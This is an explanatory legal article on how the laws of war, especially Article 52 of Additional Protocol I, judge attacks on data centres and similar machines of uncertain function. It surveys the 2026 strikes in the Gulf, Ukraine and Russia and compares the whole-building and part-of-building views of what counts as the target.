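# How the laws of war judge attacks on robots, drones and data centres of uncertain function

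## The rules on attacking objects and the order of the questions

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, are the rules on how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. They allow attacks on military objectives, such as an ammunition depot or a fighter aircraft, and prohibit attacks on civilian objects, which are all other objects. Bridges, railways and power stations have long been hard to judge under these rules because soldiers and civilians use them at the same time. Computers and robots are harder still because an observer often cannot tell from outside what the machine is doing. A cloud data centre may run a bank's accounts and an army's targeting software in the same room, and a farmer and a soldier may fly the same model of drone.

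The problem became a practical one in 2026, when attackers struck data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine (Hall 2026, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*). International lawyers have begun to analyse these cases. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt 2026), for example, examines the Russian and Ukrainian attacks.

### When the laws of war apply

The rules on attacks apply once an armed conflict exists, and whether one exists is a question of fact. The usual test appears in *How Is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024), an opinion paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that states have charged with spreading knowledge of this law. No declaration of war is needed, and a government's denial that it is fighting a war makes no difference. The drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions preferred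 "armed conflict" to "war" because a state can always call its hostile act a police action or self-defence, and the broader term leaves less room for that argument. No central authority decides whether a conflict exists. Each party has to classify the situation for itself, and the ICRC makes an independent assessment.

A resort to armed force by one state against another is enough to start an armed conflict, however short the exchange and however few people die. There are exceptions, for instance when a coast guard boards a foreign vessel over fishing rules and meets resistance. Fighting between a state and an armed group must meet a higher threshold, which depends on how organised the group is and how intense the violence has become. Experts generally accept that a cyber operation with physical effects like those of a bomb starts an armed conflict between states, but the ICRC regards the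 law as open on operations that only disrupt or disable digital infrastructure. So lawyers could say with confidence that the rules on attacks applied if one state sent a drone through the roof of another's data centre in peacetime, but not if it shut the centre down with malicious code and caused no physical damage.

Whether a state may use force in the first place is a separate question, governed by the Charter of the United Nations. Article 2(4) prohibits the use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence. The laws of war exist to protect the victims of fighting regardless of who began it, so they bind the aggressor and the state it attacks equally. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a March 2026 legal analysis in the online law and security journal Just Security, keeps the two questions separate. It treats Iran's bombardment of the United Arab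 Emirates and Bahrain as the start of an armed conflict between Iran and those two states, and does not address the Charter question.

An aggressor that bombs an ammunition depot violates the Charter but may well comply with the rules on targets. Bombing an ordinary bank violates those rules even when the state doing it is acting in lawful self-defence. The term "attack" likewise applies to both sides. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the treaty that sets out the main rules, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence".

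### Machines are objects

The treaty has one set of rules for persons and another for objects. Article 50 defines a civilian as a kind of person. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Article 41 forbids attacks on "a person" who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender or who is unable to fight because of wounds or sickness.

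Servers and armed walking robots are not persons, so in the legal sense a program that selects targets does not take a direct part in hostilities, and a disabled combat robot cannot surrender. The definition of a military objective in Article 52 determines a machine's status, regardless of what it looks like or how much it does without a human operator.

Some summaries of the law blur the distinction between people and objects. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives*, a plain-language reference entry, puts civilians who participate directly in hostilities and objects that serve to harm the enemy into a single sentence about loss of protection. It is safer to keep direct participation, which applies to people, separate from the rule for objects. People in and around a machine keep their own status, whatever the status of the machine. A civilian technician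 inside a data centre remains a civilian even if the building has become a lawful target, and the attacker has to count the technician's likely death or injury when deciding whether to strike.

### The two conditions in Article 52

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I limits attacks on objects to military objectives, which must meet two conditions. First, they must "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action". Second, their "total or partial destruction, capture or neutralization" must offer "a definite military advantage" in "the circumstances ruling at the time".

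The first condition is that the object contributes to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, use or purpose. A tank contributes by its nature, because it is military even when parked. A mountain bridge may contribute by its location. Use means what the object is doing now, and purpose means what the enemy intends to do with it later. Data centres and commercial drones are not inherently military, so the argument about them is nearly always over use or purpose.

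The second condition concerns what the attacker gains, and an object loses its protection only if both conditions are met. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a primer from July 2026, warns that neither condition may be presumed from the other, though it concedes that in ordinary cases the second follows easily once the first holds. If a warehouse is about to send drone parts to the front, destroying it stops the delivery. The second condition can fail, however, when the facts have changed. If the army emptied the warehouse last week and has no plan to return, bombing it would now gain nothing, and it is a civilian object again, even if the attacker's intelligence file still describes a military depot.

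Under Article 52, an object's status depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time", so it can change if the object's military role depends on its use or purpose. A building can be civilian on Monday, a military objective on Wednesday and civilian again by the weekend. Changing how a warehouse is used takes lorries and some days of loading, while a server's use may change in minutes.

The treaty defines civilian objects only as "all objects which are not military objectives". Sassòli and Cameron, two scholars of the laws of war, point out that this body of law rarely defines what is permitted, but they think it had to here because nobody could define civilian objects by what they are. They also think the wording is useful because it emphasises how few objects are lawful targets.

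Every object is therefore either a military objective or a civilian object. "Dual-use object" is a convenient everyday name for something that serves military and civilian users at once, but it is not a legal category, and any object it describes already meets the first condition. Words such as "critical" or "essential", which are common in public statements after a strike, do not affect the classification either. The Just Security primer gives the example of a power plant that supplies a military command post and sends an overwhelming share of its output to civilians. The plant still contributes effectively to military action. The civilian share matters later, when the attacker weighs the expected harm.

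An attacker must also assess each object individually. It cannot declare the enemy's "energy sector" a military objective and then attack a list of refineries, and by the same reasoning it cannot declare "the cloud" a military objective. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, judges of the International Criminal Court held in the Katanga case that commanders who wish to target civilian objects of unclear nature must determine the military advantage for each one.

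### States outside the treaty

Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it. As of June 2024, the United Nations list of parties included Russia, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kuwait, but not Iran, Israel or the United States. Iran and the United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign it.

These three states still have to obey the rules set out above because the rules are also customary law, which binds all states, whether or not they signed a treaty, because states in general follow it as law. The Just Security primer collects the evidence for this. The International Court of Justice has called distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives and fighters, a "cardinal principle" that binds every state. The ICRC's study of customary law includes the Article 52 definition, and so does the United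 States Department of Defense's manual on the law of war. The manual is especially relevant because the United States is the most prominent state outside the treaty.

When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, some of the bombing states, including the United States and France, were not parties to the treaty. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal still applied the Article 52 definition. According to the Practical Guide, the committee reasoned that the definition applied even to states that had not ratified the treaty.

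The source of the rules therefore differs from war to war. The treaty applies directly between Russia and Ukraine. Customary law applies between Iran and its opponents, and it defines a military objective in the same words. States still disagree about what those words cover. The United States, for example, reads "military action" more broadly than most states do, to include some economic activity that sustains a war. Some articles of the treaty also lack an undisputed equivalent in customary law.

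### The order of the questions

A military lawyer who advises on a strike, or a court that examines one afterwards, can take the rules as a series of questions:

1. What exactly is the target: a building, a part of it, or a single machine?
2. Does that object make an effective contribution to military action?
3. Would its destruction, capture or neutralisation bring a definite military advantage at the time?
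4. How sure is the attacker of these answers?
5. What harm to civilians and civilian objects should the attacker expect, and would it be excessive?
6. What feasible precautions would reduce that harm?

The second and third questions are the two halves of Article 52(2). The fourth is included because attackers act on incomplete information, and the treaty has a rule on doubt for objects that normally serve civilians. The fifth is the proportionality rule, which bans an attack if the expected incidental harm (death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects, from a strike aimed at something else) would be excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The sixth covers steps practicable in the circumstances, such as using a different weapon or attacking at a different hour.

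A "no" to the second or third question ends the inquiry. A deliberate attack on a civilian object is unlawful, even with a precise missile on a night when the building is empty, because without a military objective there is nothing lawful to weigh the harm against. After a "yes", the attacker must still move on to the next question, and the attack is lawful only if it passes them all. Public argument tends to err in both directions. The Just Security primer describes one camp that believes any strike on a facility still serving civilians is illegal, and another that believes any military connection, however thin, makes a facility a lawful target.

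The order of the questions is more logical than chronological. The duty to take precautions includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, so a commander is already working on the sixth question while answering the first. The answer to the sixth can also change the answer to the fifth, since a smaller bomb may reduce the expected harm enough that it is no longer excessive. A few objects keep additional protection even after they qualify as military objectives. Article 54 of the treaty protects things that civilians need to survive, such as drinking water installations, and Article 56 protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, but neither article mentions data centres.

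### What runs inside a data centre

A data centre is a facility that houses many networked computers, called servers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Some organisations own data centres for their private use. In cloud computing, a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft owns the servers and rents their capacity to customers over a network. A customer usually chooses a cloud region, a geographic area where the provider runs a group of data centres. Providers commonly divide a region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that a fire or power failure in one zone does not shut down the others.

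Customers use a data centre's servers to run workloads, which are computing jobs or services such as a payment system, a hospital's records system or a program that sorts drone video. Software can divide one physical server among several customers, and it can often move a workload to another server or another site. Customers also keep copies of their data in several data centres so that they don't lose the data if they lose one centre.

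Artificial intelligence has two kinds of workload, training and inference. Training produces a model by having large numbers of chips process examples and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve, which can take weeks or months for a large model. Inference is running the finished model on new material, for example to pick out vehicles in an image that has just arrived. The distinction matters legally because Article 52 applies to the circumstances at the time of the attack. A finished model is essentially a file that its owner can copy elsewhere, and the servers that trained it may since have been given other work. The Just Security analysis of the Amazon strikes therefore holds that past training alone does not make a data centre a military objective.

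Latency, the time that data takes to travel, is an obstacle to using AI in fast-moving operations, so armed forces try to put computing power near where they need it, or on the weapon or vehicle itself. A data centre close to the fighting is therefore a more plausible host for military inference than one on another continent, but its location does not establish what it is used for.

Very little of this is visible from outside. An observer can count the tanks that cross a bridge, but a satellite photograph of a data centre shows a large building with cooling equipment, generators and perhaps a substation. An analyst can use these to estimate how much power the site draws, and from that roughly how much computing it does, but not who the computing is for. A retailer and an air force can use the same chips. When data is encrypted and many customers share one hall, even the provider's staff may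 not know what a particular customer is computing.

Public contracts are limited evidence of how a building is used, because they show that a company serves an army but seldom identify the building involved. Amazon is one of four companies that hold the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, but when the Just Security analysis appeared in March 2026, no public information established whether the United States, or any other party to the conflict, had used the Amazon data centres that Iran attacked.

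## The attacks on data centres in 2026

Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck data centres between March and October 2026, and the United States and Israel reportedly did too. The physical damage is mostly well established, because the companies that own the sites acknowledged it. Much less is publicly known about what the servers were doing at the time. The attackers gave reasons for some of the strikes, but none is reported to have released supporting evidence, and the companies have said little about whose work the servers were running.

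### The Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states the same day. On 1 March, according to Just Security, Shahed 136 attack drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. A strike in Bahrain damaged a third soon afterwards.

AWS at first reported only that "objects" had caused "fire and sparks". On 2 March it said that drones had directly hit two of its buildings in the UAE and that a drone had damaged one in Bahrain by striking close to it (statement reproduced in w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, 2026). *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company on structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Neither Chan nor Just Security mentions anyone killed or injured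 at the three sites.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the strikes took down two of the UAE region's three availability zones, one more than AWS designs a region to lose. Bahrain lost one zone to a power failure. Three large UAE banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank) reported disruption, as did the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan and the taxi and delivery app Careem. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that AWS also acknowledged that the damage impaired services government bodies relied on.

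Chan described the disruption as localised and limited, unlike earlier AWS software failures that had caused outages worldwide. In an early update quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, AWS said it expected recovery to take "at least a day", but the UAE sites were still not working normally eleven days after the strikes.

SMEX, a digital rights organisation that works on West Asia and North Africa, writes that Iranian attacks in March and April did further damage to AWS facilities in Bahrain. It gives no exact dates, and they are not in AWS's public record either. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* reports that when the Bahrain region failed again later in March, AWS's status page listed no new event and still showed an update from 3 March.

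On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. CRN's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) adds that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones. Bahrain had lost only one zone on 1 March, because of a power failure, so the later strikes probably did most of the lasting harm there. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* (2026) noted that recovery in the other two UAE zones was still incomplete. One of those two had stayed up on 1 March, and it is unclear when or how it failed. AWS said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

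Iran gave more than one reason for the attacks. State television said that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that carried them out, wanted to find out "the role of these centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". According to Tom's Hardware, the IRGC also said that it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military workloads there. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the IRGC was still trying to discover the centres' military use and the second implies that it already knew. The damage in Bahrain also casts some doubt on the second reason, because the drone hit something near the data centre. It may have missed the centre or been aimed at another target.

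AWS declined to comment on the claim about military workloads. Most of the indirect evidence is against it, at least for sensitive American work. According to Just Security, Pentagon rules require cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States unless it is held on Department of Defense premises or an official authorises an exception. The struck sites were not on American bases, and Just Security knew of no such authorisation. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that facilities in the United States hold the more sensitive government workloads, but that "contractor and non-operational data" might have been affected. Nobody has published comparable information about the armed forces of the UAE, Bahrain or Israel, so some military use remains possible.

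Ten days after the first strikes, Iran's Tasnim news agency warned that American companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets. It listed about 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, and called them "enemy technology infrastructure". According to SMEX's summary, Tasnim cited the companies' sales to Israel as the reason and did not describe what each site was doing. SMEX also mentions damage to a UAE facility of Pure DC, a British operator that then paused its investments in the region, but does not give the date or cause.

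### Tehran

Far less is documented about Tehran. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in the city, one of them reportedly linked to the IRGC. It does not give dates, identify the other site, or report a stated reason for the strikes or any effect on civilians. Just Security's account of the first weeks of the war does not mention these strikes.

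Two is therefore a reported minimum, and it is unclear whether the Tehran strikes came before or after those on Amazon. The common description of the Amazon strikes as the first of their kind does not settle the order. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called them the first confirmed military attack on a "hyperscale" cloud provider, meaning one of the largest, and SMEX called them the first deliberate attack on commercial data centres. Neither description rules out an earlier strike on a data centre that the IRGC ran for itself.

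### Ukraine

Russian strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure intensified in September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, dated the change to the middle of the month, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). In *Росія виступила з цинічною заявою щодо ударів по дата-центрах України*, a report for the news agency RBC-Ukraine, Капітонова (2026) says the series of strikes began on 23 September. The institute's date may be earlier because it counted attacks on telecommunications sites as well as data centres.

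The strikes of 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Ukrainian officials. Over the following days the attacks disrupted the internet providers Utel and Pavutyna, the file-sharing service Fex.net and the online systems of a chain of bookshops. One strike destroyed a data centre that housed equipment of the hosting company MiroHost, affecting about 5% of its clients.

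Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes the next strikes. On 25 September Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that contains a Datagroup data centre. The centre was damaged, but Datagroup said all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day Russian forces hit another office building, where the company Cosmonova had to shut down its data centre, and several television channels went off the air.

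The targets of the strikes on 28 September are harder to identify. A drone hit an office building in Dnipro and caused casualties, but the regional administration did not name the companies inside. A strike in Kyiv set fire to a building of the National Academy of Sciences, where one person died and three were injured. The German embassy and an office of the telecommunications company Ukrtelecom are nearby. The strikes may have been aimed at digital infrastructure and missed, or they may have had nothing to do with it, so the casualties do not belong in a count of people killed in strikes on data centres.

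Reports differ on how many data centres were damaged. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, counted at least six, as well as damaged infrastructure of Ukrtelecom and the mobile operator Kyivstar. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026) reported that data centres belonging to at least eight companies were damaged or destroyed. The second figure counts companies rather than data centres, so the two are not directly comparable.

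On 26 September, Russia's Defence Ministry said it attacked the data centres because they "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". The claim was about present use, but it referred to data centres in general. The next day the ministry posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!", a joke about people losing their internet connection. RBC-Ukraine took the post as an admission that the aim was to cut civilians off.

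Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, instead alleged that Russia wanted to interrupt warnings about incoming missiles and drones, according to Ракурс's *Россия ударила по дата-центрам, чтобы прервать уведомления о воздушных угрозах, заявил Сибига*. The Institute for the Study of War saw the attacks as an attempt to weaken the economy during battlefield setbacks. None of these accounts includes direct evidence of what Russian planners knew or intended. Armiya TV, which covers the armed forces, was one of the channels that went off the air, but this does not show that the same servers handled intelligence.

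Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi responded that "all infrastructure is at risk" and would remain so until the war ended. Officials said they were moving equipment underground and some infrastructure abroad. Ukraine already kept critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage.

### Russia

Ukraine struck back within two weeks, first at Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex runs a search engine, taxis, food delivery, payments and a cloud service that had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026. Drones hit three of its six data centres in four days.

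The first attack was at Sasovo in the Ryazan region, on the night of 7 to 8 October. It started a fire and shut the site down completely, but nobody was hurt. The site housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI models. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that the data centre is inside a machine-tool plant that has been under British sanctions since 2024 for its involvement with Russia's defence sector. It was unclear that day whether the drones were meant for the plant, the data centre or both. Asked about the strike that evening, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centres and added, "We hit back," which suggests that the data centre was at least one of the targets.

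The second strike, on 9 October, hit Kaluga. According to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026), Fire Point, the Ukrainian maker of the FP-1 drone, said its drones had disabled several modules of Yandex's largest data centre, which had a design capacity of 63 megawatts. (Operators measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw.) Yandex confirmed that part of the site was out of action and said no employees were injured. The third strike, on 11 October, shut down a data centre near Vladimir that housed the remaining supercomputer. Together the three sites had a capacity of about 115 megawatts.

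Yandex had regularly rehearsed the loss of one data centre by switching it off and moving its load to the other five. With three damaged at once, Yandex no longer had enough spare capacity and put its cloud into emergency mode. Russians could not order taxis, pay, check their email or use Yandex's voice assistant. Outages also spread to companies that rented space from Yandex or otherwise depended on its servers, including T-Bank, Russian Railways, the mobile operator MegaFon and the retailer Magnit. Yandex has not disclosed how many of its cloud customers lost service.

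On 14 October drones hit a data centre and AI hub of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, at Balakovo in the Saratov region, and on 18 October they hit a data centre in St Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte. Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) gives these dates and describes all three companies hit as guarded about the damage. Arbitration courts, which hear commercial disputes in Russia, reportedly had to cancel or postpone sessions. The Associated Press does not link this disruption or most of the other outages to a particular strike, so the separate effects of the Balakovo and St Petersburg attacks are hard to establish.

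Ukraine's stated reason was retaliation, with Zelensky telling reporters, "We always respond in kind." He did not say that the Yandex sites served the Russian armed forces, and whether retaliation can justify a strike is a separate legal question. The sanctions on the Sasovo plant are evidence about the plant, but not about the work on Yandex's servers. Several analysts have called the strikes a blow to Russia's AI ambitions. They may well be right, but harm to Russia's AI industry does not show that the servers were doing military work.

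The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the facilities hit in October at roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. The figure comes from the newspaper's article of 12 October, published before the Sberbank and VKontakte strikes, so it probably covers only the three Yandex sites.

Most services came back within days or weeks as Yandex shifted work elsewhere, but the buildings will take longer to restore. Experts told the Russian business daily Kommersant that they expected replacing the equipment to take about six months. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that it might take more than a year or prove impossible, because soot ruins electronics and sanctions make advanced chips hard to buy. By late October Yandex had moved all three supercomputers to a new location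 and withdrawn its revenue forecast for the year.

Yandex gave the firmest figure for permanent loss on 10 November, when it said it could not recover 2.84% of the customer data in its cloud but had restored access to the rest (Meduza, *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). The lost data could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes, and all of it belonged to customers who had no backups on the platform.

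### The strikes site by site

These accounts mention no strike on a data centre after 18 October. The November articles in Meduza and The Moscow Times cover repairs and data loss from the October attacks and report no new ones. This is only weak evidence that the attacks have stopped, because several of the Ukrainian data centres were in ordinary office buildings, and a later strike on one could easily be mistaken for a strike on an office.

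| Site | Date in 2026 | Attacker | Stated reason | Public evidence of military use | Known civilian effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AWS sites, UAE | 1 March | Iran | To identify their role in supporting the enemy | None for these sites | Banks, payments and apps disrupted; data in one zone lost |
| AWS sites, Bahrain | About 1 March; again in March and April | Iran | Hosting of US military workloads | None for these sites | Region effectively offline; data lost |
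| At least two data centres, Tehran | Not established | United States and Israel (reported) | None reported | One reportedly linked to the IRGC | None reported |
| MiroHost, Utel, Pavutyna and other sites, mainly Kyiv | From 23 September | Russia | Processing of intelligence data | None published | About 100,000 households offline on 23 September |
| Datagroup, Kyiv | 25 September | Russia | Same | None published | Services continued from backup sites |
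| Cosmonova, Kyiv | 26 September | Russia | Same | None published | Television channels off the air |
| Yandex, Sasovo | 8 October | Ukraine | Retaliation | Inside a sanctioned plant; none for the servers | Full shutdown; nobody hurt |
| Yandex, Kaluga | 9 October | Ukraine | Retaliation | None published | Partial shutdown; no employees hurt |
| Yandex, Vladimir | 11 October | Ukraine | Retaliation | None published | Full shutdown; payments, taxis and deliveries disrupted |
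| Sberbank, Balakovo | 14 October | Ukraine | None specific to this site | None published | Banking disruption, not clearly traceable to this strike |
| VKontakte, St Petersburg | 18 October | Ukraine | None specific to this site | None published | Not separately reported |

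## What exactly is the target: building, server or data

Lawyers have to identify the object of an attack before they can ask whether it contributes to military action. This is easy for a tank, but in an attack on a data centre the object could be the building, one hall, a single server or the files stored on it. That choice can determine whether the strike is lawful.

A hypothetical data centre has a single building with four halls of 10,000 servers each. The armed forces rent 2,000 servers in Hall 3 to analyse drone video, and banks, shops and four hospitals rent the other 38,000. The centre has 120 staff by day and 15 by night. A sister site can take on half of the military work after six hours, and rebuilding the centre would take 30 days.

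Suppose the video analysis satisfies both conditions of Article 52. If the whole building counts as one object, all four halls are part of one military objective, even though the army rents only 5% of the servers. If each server counts as a separate object, the building contains 2,000 military objectives and 38,000 civilian objects, and a missile aimed at Hall 1 is a deliberate attack on civilian objects.

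### Companies, networks and campuses

A party may not treat a whole sector as one target, which limits how broadly a target can be defined. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the conflict in the Middle East state, for example, that a party may not classify the enemy's entire electricity grid as a military objective. A grid includes substations that serve only homes, and classifying the whole grid at once would remove their protection without anyone having checked them.

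A company is an even poorer candidate, because it is a legal entity that owns objects and not an object itself. American companies' sales to Israel, which Iran's Tasnim news agency cited against them, therefore do not make their sites lawful targets. According to Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes, the object attacked must itself serve the military or be certain to do so in future.

*Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* (2017), by the International Law Association's study group on the conduct of hostilities, discusses a rough precedent from the Falklands war of 1982. The British government had a general power to requisition merchant ships, and the ships that carried its troops were plainly military objectives. But in the study group's view, that power alone would not have made the rest of the merchant fleet a target. A ship could become a target before it was requisitioned only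 once it was possible to tell that the government was going to take that particular ship. A framework contract with a cloud provider is much like the requisition power, because it does not identify a particular building.

Strikes on several sites with the same owner must also be judged one by one. In July 2026 Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, and killed eight employees. President Zelensky said that the warehouses supplied components for drones. Just Security's primer notes that even if he was right about one warehouse, that would not decide the status of the other. The same applies to Ukraine's three strikes on Yandex. Russia's claim that Ukrainian data centres process intelligence data would have to be true of each centre that Russian forces targeted.

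The study group treats each immovable building or structure as a separate object, even when ordinary language has a single word for a group of them. If a school has five buildings and soldiers store ammunition in one, only that one can become a military objective. In a fuel depot, only the tanks that hold military fuel can. "Campus", "availability zone" and "cloud region" are also names for groups, so an attacker has to assess each building within them separately.

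Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the laws of war, writes in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021) that two adjacent buildings generally remain separate objects even if a tunnel or covered walkway connects them. A shared power supply is an even weaker link. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of an electricity grid that feeds two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. If an attacker sabotages the grid so that both centres catch fire, the one holding the records is still a civilian object, and the damage to it is incidental harm.

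The study group considers harder cases, such as whether two houses that share a wall are one building and whether a minaret is separate from its mosque. It recommends drawing the boundary as narrowly as is reasonable, because the rules exist to protect civilians. The Yandex site at Sasovo, inside a machine-tool plant under sanctions, raises the same problem. Any military work in the plant might affect the servers' status if they shared a building with the machine tools, but not if they had a building of their own.

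Even if two buildings on a campus are both military objectives, the attacker may not simply bombard the ground between them as well. Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives as one in a town or other area with a similar concentration of civilians or civilian objects.

### One building with many tenants

The more serious disagreement is about a single building that is only partly in military use. Most of the study group thought the entire building becomes a military objective, so that an army using one flat or the roof of a tower block makes the whole block a target. The United States and Israel take this position. So does Denmark, whose 2020 military manual treats the whole of a dual-use object as a military objective.

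The study group gives two arguments for the majority view. The first is that Article 52 divides objects into two classes, and a building is the most natural thing to call an object. The second is that the laws of war are supposed to bind both sides equally. If a floor's status depended on whether the attacker could hit that floor alone, an army with precise weapons would face stricter rules than one without them. The treaty does take an attacker's abilities into account when it requires "feasible" precautions, but that word does not appear in its definition of a military objective.

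Schmitt holds the minority view that an "object" can be any distinct, tangible entity, so a building can be a collection of objects, such as flats, a basement and a roof. If the attacker can identify the part in military use and strike it separately, that part alone is the military objective and the rest remains civilian. Otherwise, the whole building is the target, as on the majority view. Some members of the study group agreed with him, but in 2021 he knew of no state that did.

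He has practical reasons for this. Officers who plan a precise strike already think of the command post on the top floor as their target, not the building under it. A small munition can sometimes collapse the ceiling of one storey, and a helicopter's gun can hit an outside flat without doing much damage to the flats next to it. In his view, destroying the entire building when such a strike was possible would be an indiscriminate attack, because the attacker would not have directed it at the specific military objective.

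Schmitt also responds to the argument from equality. He points out that the ban on area bombardment already affects armies differently, since an army that can hit two separate targets individually may not treat them as one, and that the precautions rule does too. These rules show that armies with different abilities can have different duties, but they do not fully answer the objection. They concern how to carry out an attack, whereas Schmitt would let the attacker's equipment determine how the building is classified. On the same night, Hall 1 of the invented data centre could be a civilian object for one army and part of a military objective for its less well-equipped ally.

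The majority view is awkward too, because a very small military tenancy is enough to change the status of everything in the building. How much protection the other tenants keep then depends on whether damage to their part counts as incidental harm, and supporters of the whole-building view disagree about this.

The best-known example is the Al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza, a 12-storey building with civilian flats and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israeli forces destroyed it on 15 May 2021, after giving an hour's warning in which the occupants got out. Israel said that Hamas had military facilities on several floors and that it was impossible to take down those floors alone. If both statements were true, the tower was a single military objective even by Schmitt's test, so the case does not help decide between the two views. They would have given different answers if Israel could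 have hit the floors separately.

Recent statements from the ICRC leave some room for the minority view. According to Schmitt, the organisation has treated a partly military building as one military objective. But Zhou, writing as an ICRC legal adviser in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026), says that military use may turn digital infrastructure "or parts of it" into a military objective. The ICRC's answer on data centres similarly refers to a centre "or parts thereof". Neither text explains how to divide a building, so it would be unwise to read them as a change of position.

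On the majority view, the target in the invented data centre example is the building. On Schmitt's view, it might be the part of Hall 3 where the army's servers stand, if the attacker knows where they are and has a weapon that can confine the damage to that area. Probably no bomb or drone could do this. According to Just Security, a physical strike is unlikely to damage one server without affecting others in the same building, especially because of fire. A hall with its own walls and fire protection is a more realistic target than a rack of servers, but Hall 3 also contains 8,000 servers that civilians rent.

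In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) start from the same physical facts but conclude that an attack on a mixed data centre risks being indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They rely on Rule 112 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations. As they read it, a cyber attack on a mostly civilian data centre is indiscriminate if the attacker could have used a more focused cyber weapon against the military servers. The rule therefore supports their argument when a more focused attack is possible. When it is not, their conclusion follows only if each server is a separate object regardless of what the attacker can do. On the majority view, a missile aimed at the building is aimed at a specific military objective, and on Schmitt's view, the whole building is the target because the attacker has no precise option.

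### When the work moves between servers

Both views originated with flats and floors, which stay in place, but a computing workload may move. Daniel Sävland (2026), a Swedish army captain, describes this difficulty in *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?* ("Which server may I attack?"). In his example, a brigade in the far north of Scandinavia discovers a digital service that combines sensor reports and passes the results to enemy commanders. The service runs in a commercial cloud that also carries civilian services and can move the computing between physical servers. The brigade's staff cannot say whether the target is one server, several servers or the entire data centre.

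Schmitt's test depends on the attacker's ability to identify the part in military use. If software reassigns the work every few minutes, a report that names a server will be out of date before a drone arrives. The smallest part that the attacker can identify is then the whole group of servers on which the software may place the work. In the invented data centre, the two views give these results:

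| Where the software can place the military work | Target on the whole-building view | Target on Schmitt's view |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the 2,000 rented servers | The building | The area that holds those servers, if the attacker can locate it and strike it separately |
| On any server in Hall 3 | The building | Hall 3, on the same condition |
| On any server in the building | The building | The building |
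| In the building or at the sister site | Each building that does the work or is going to do it | The same buildings, or an area inside one if the attacker can isolate it |

The more freely military work can move between servers in a building, the less the minority view protects the other tenants. A hospital that shares the building is better off if the army's servers are in a fixed and known place. The majority view is easier to apply because the building remains a military objective for as long as the work runs anywhere inside it, so nobody has to track which servers are running it.

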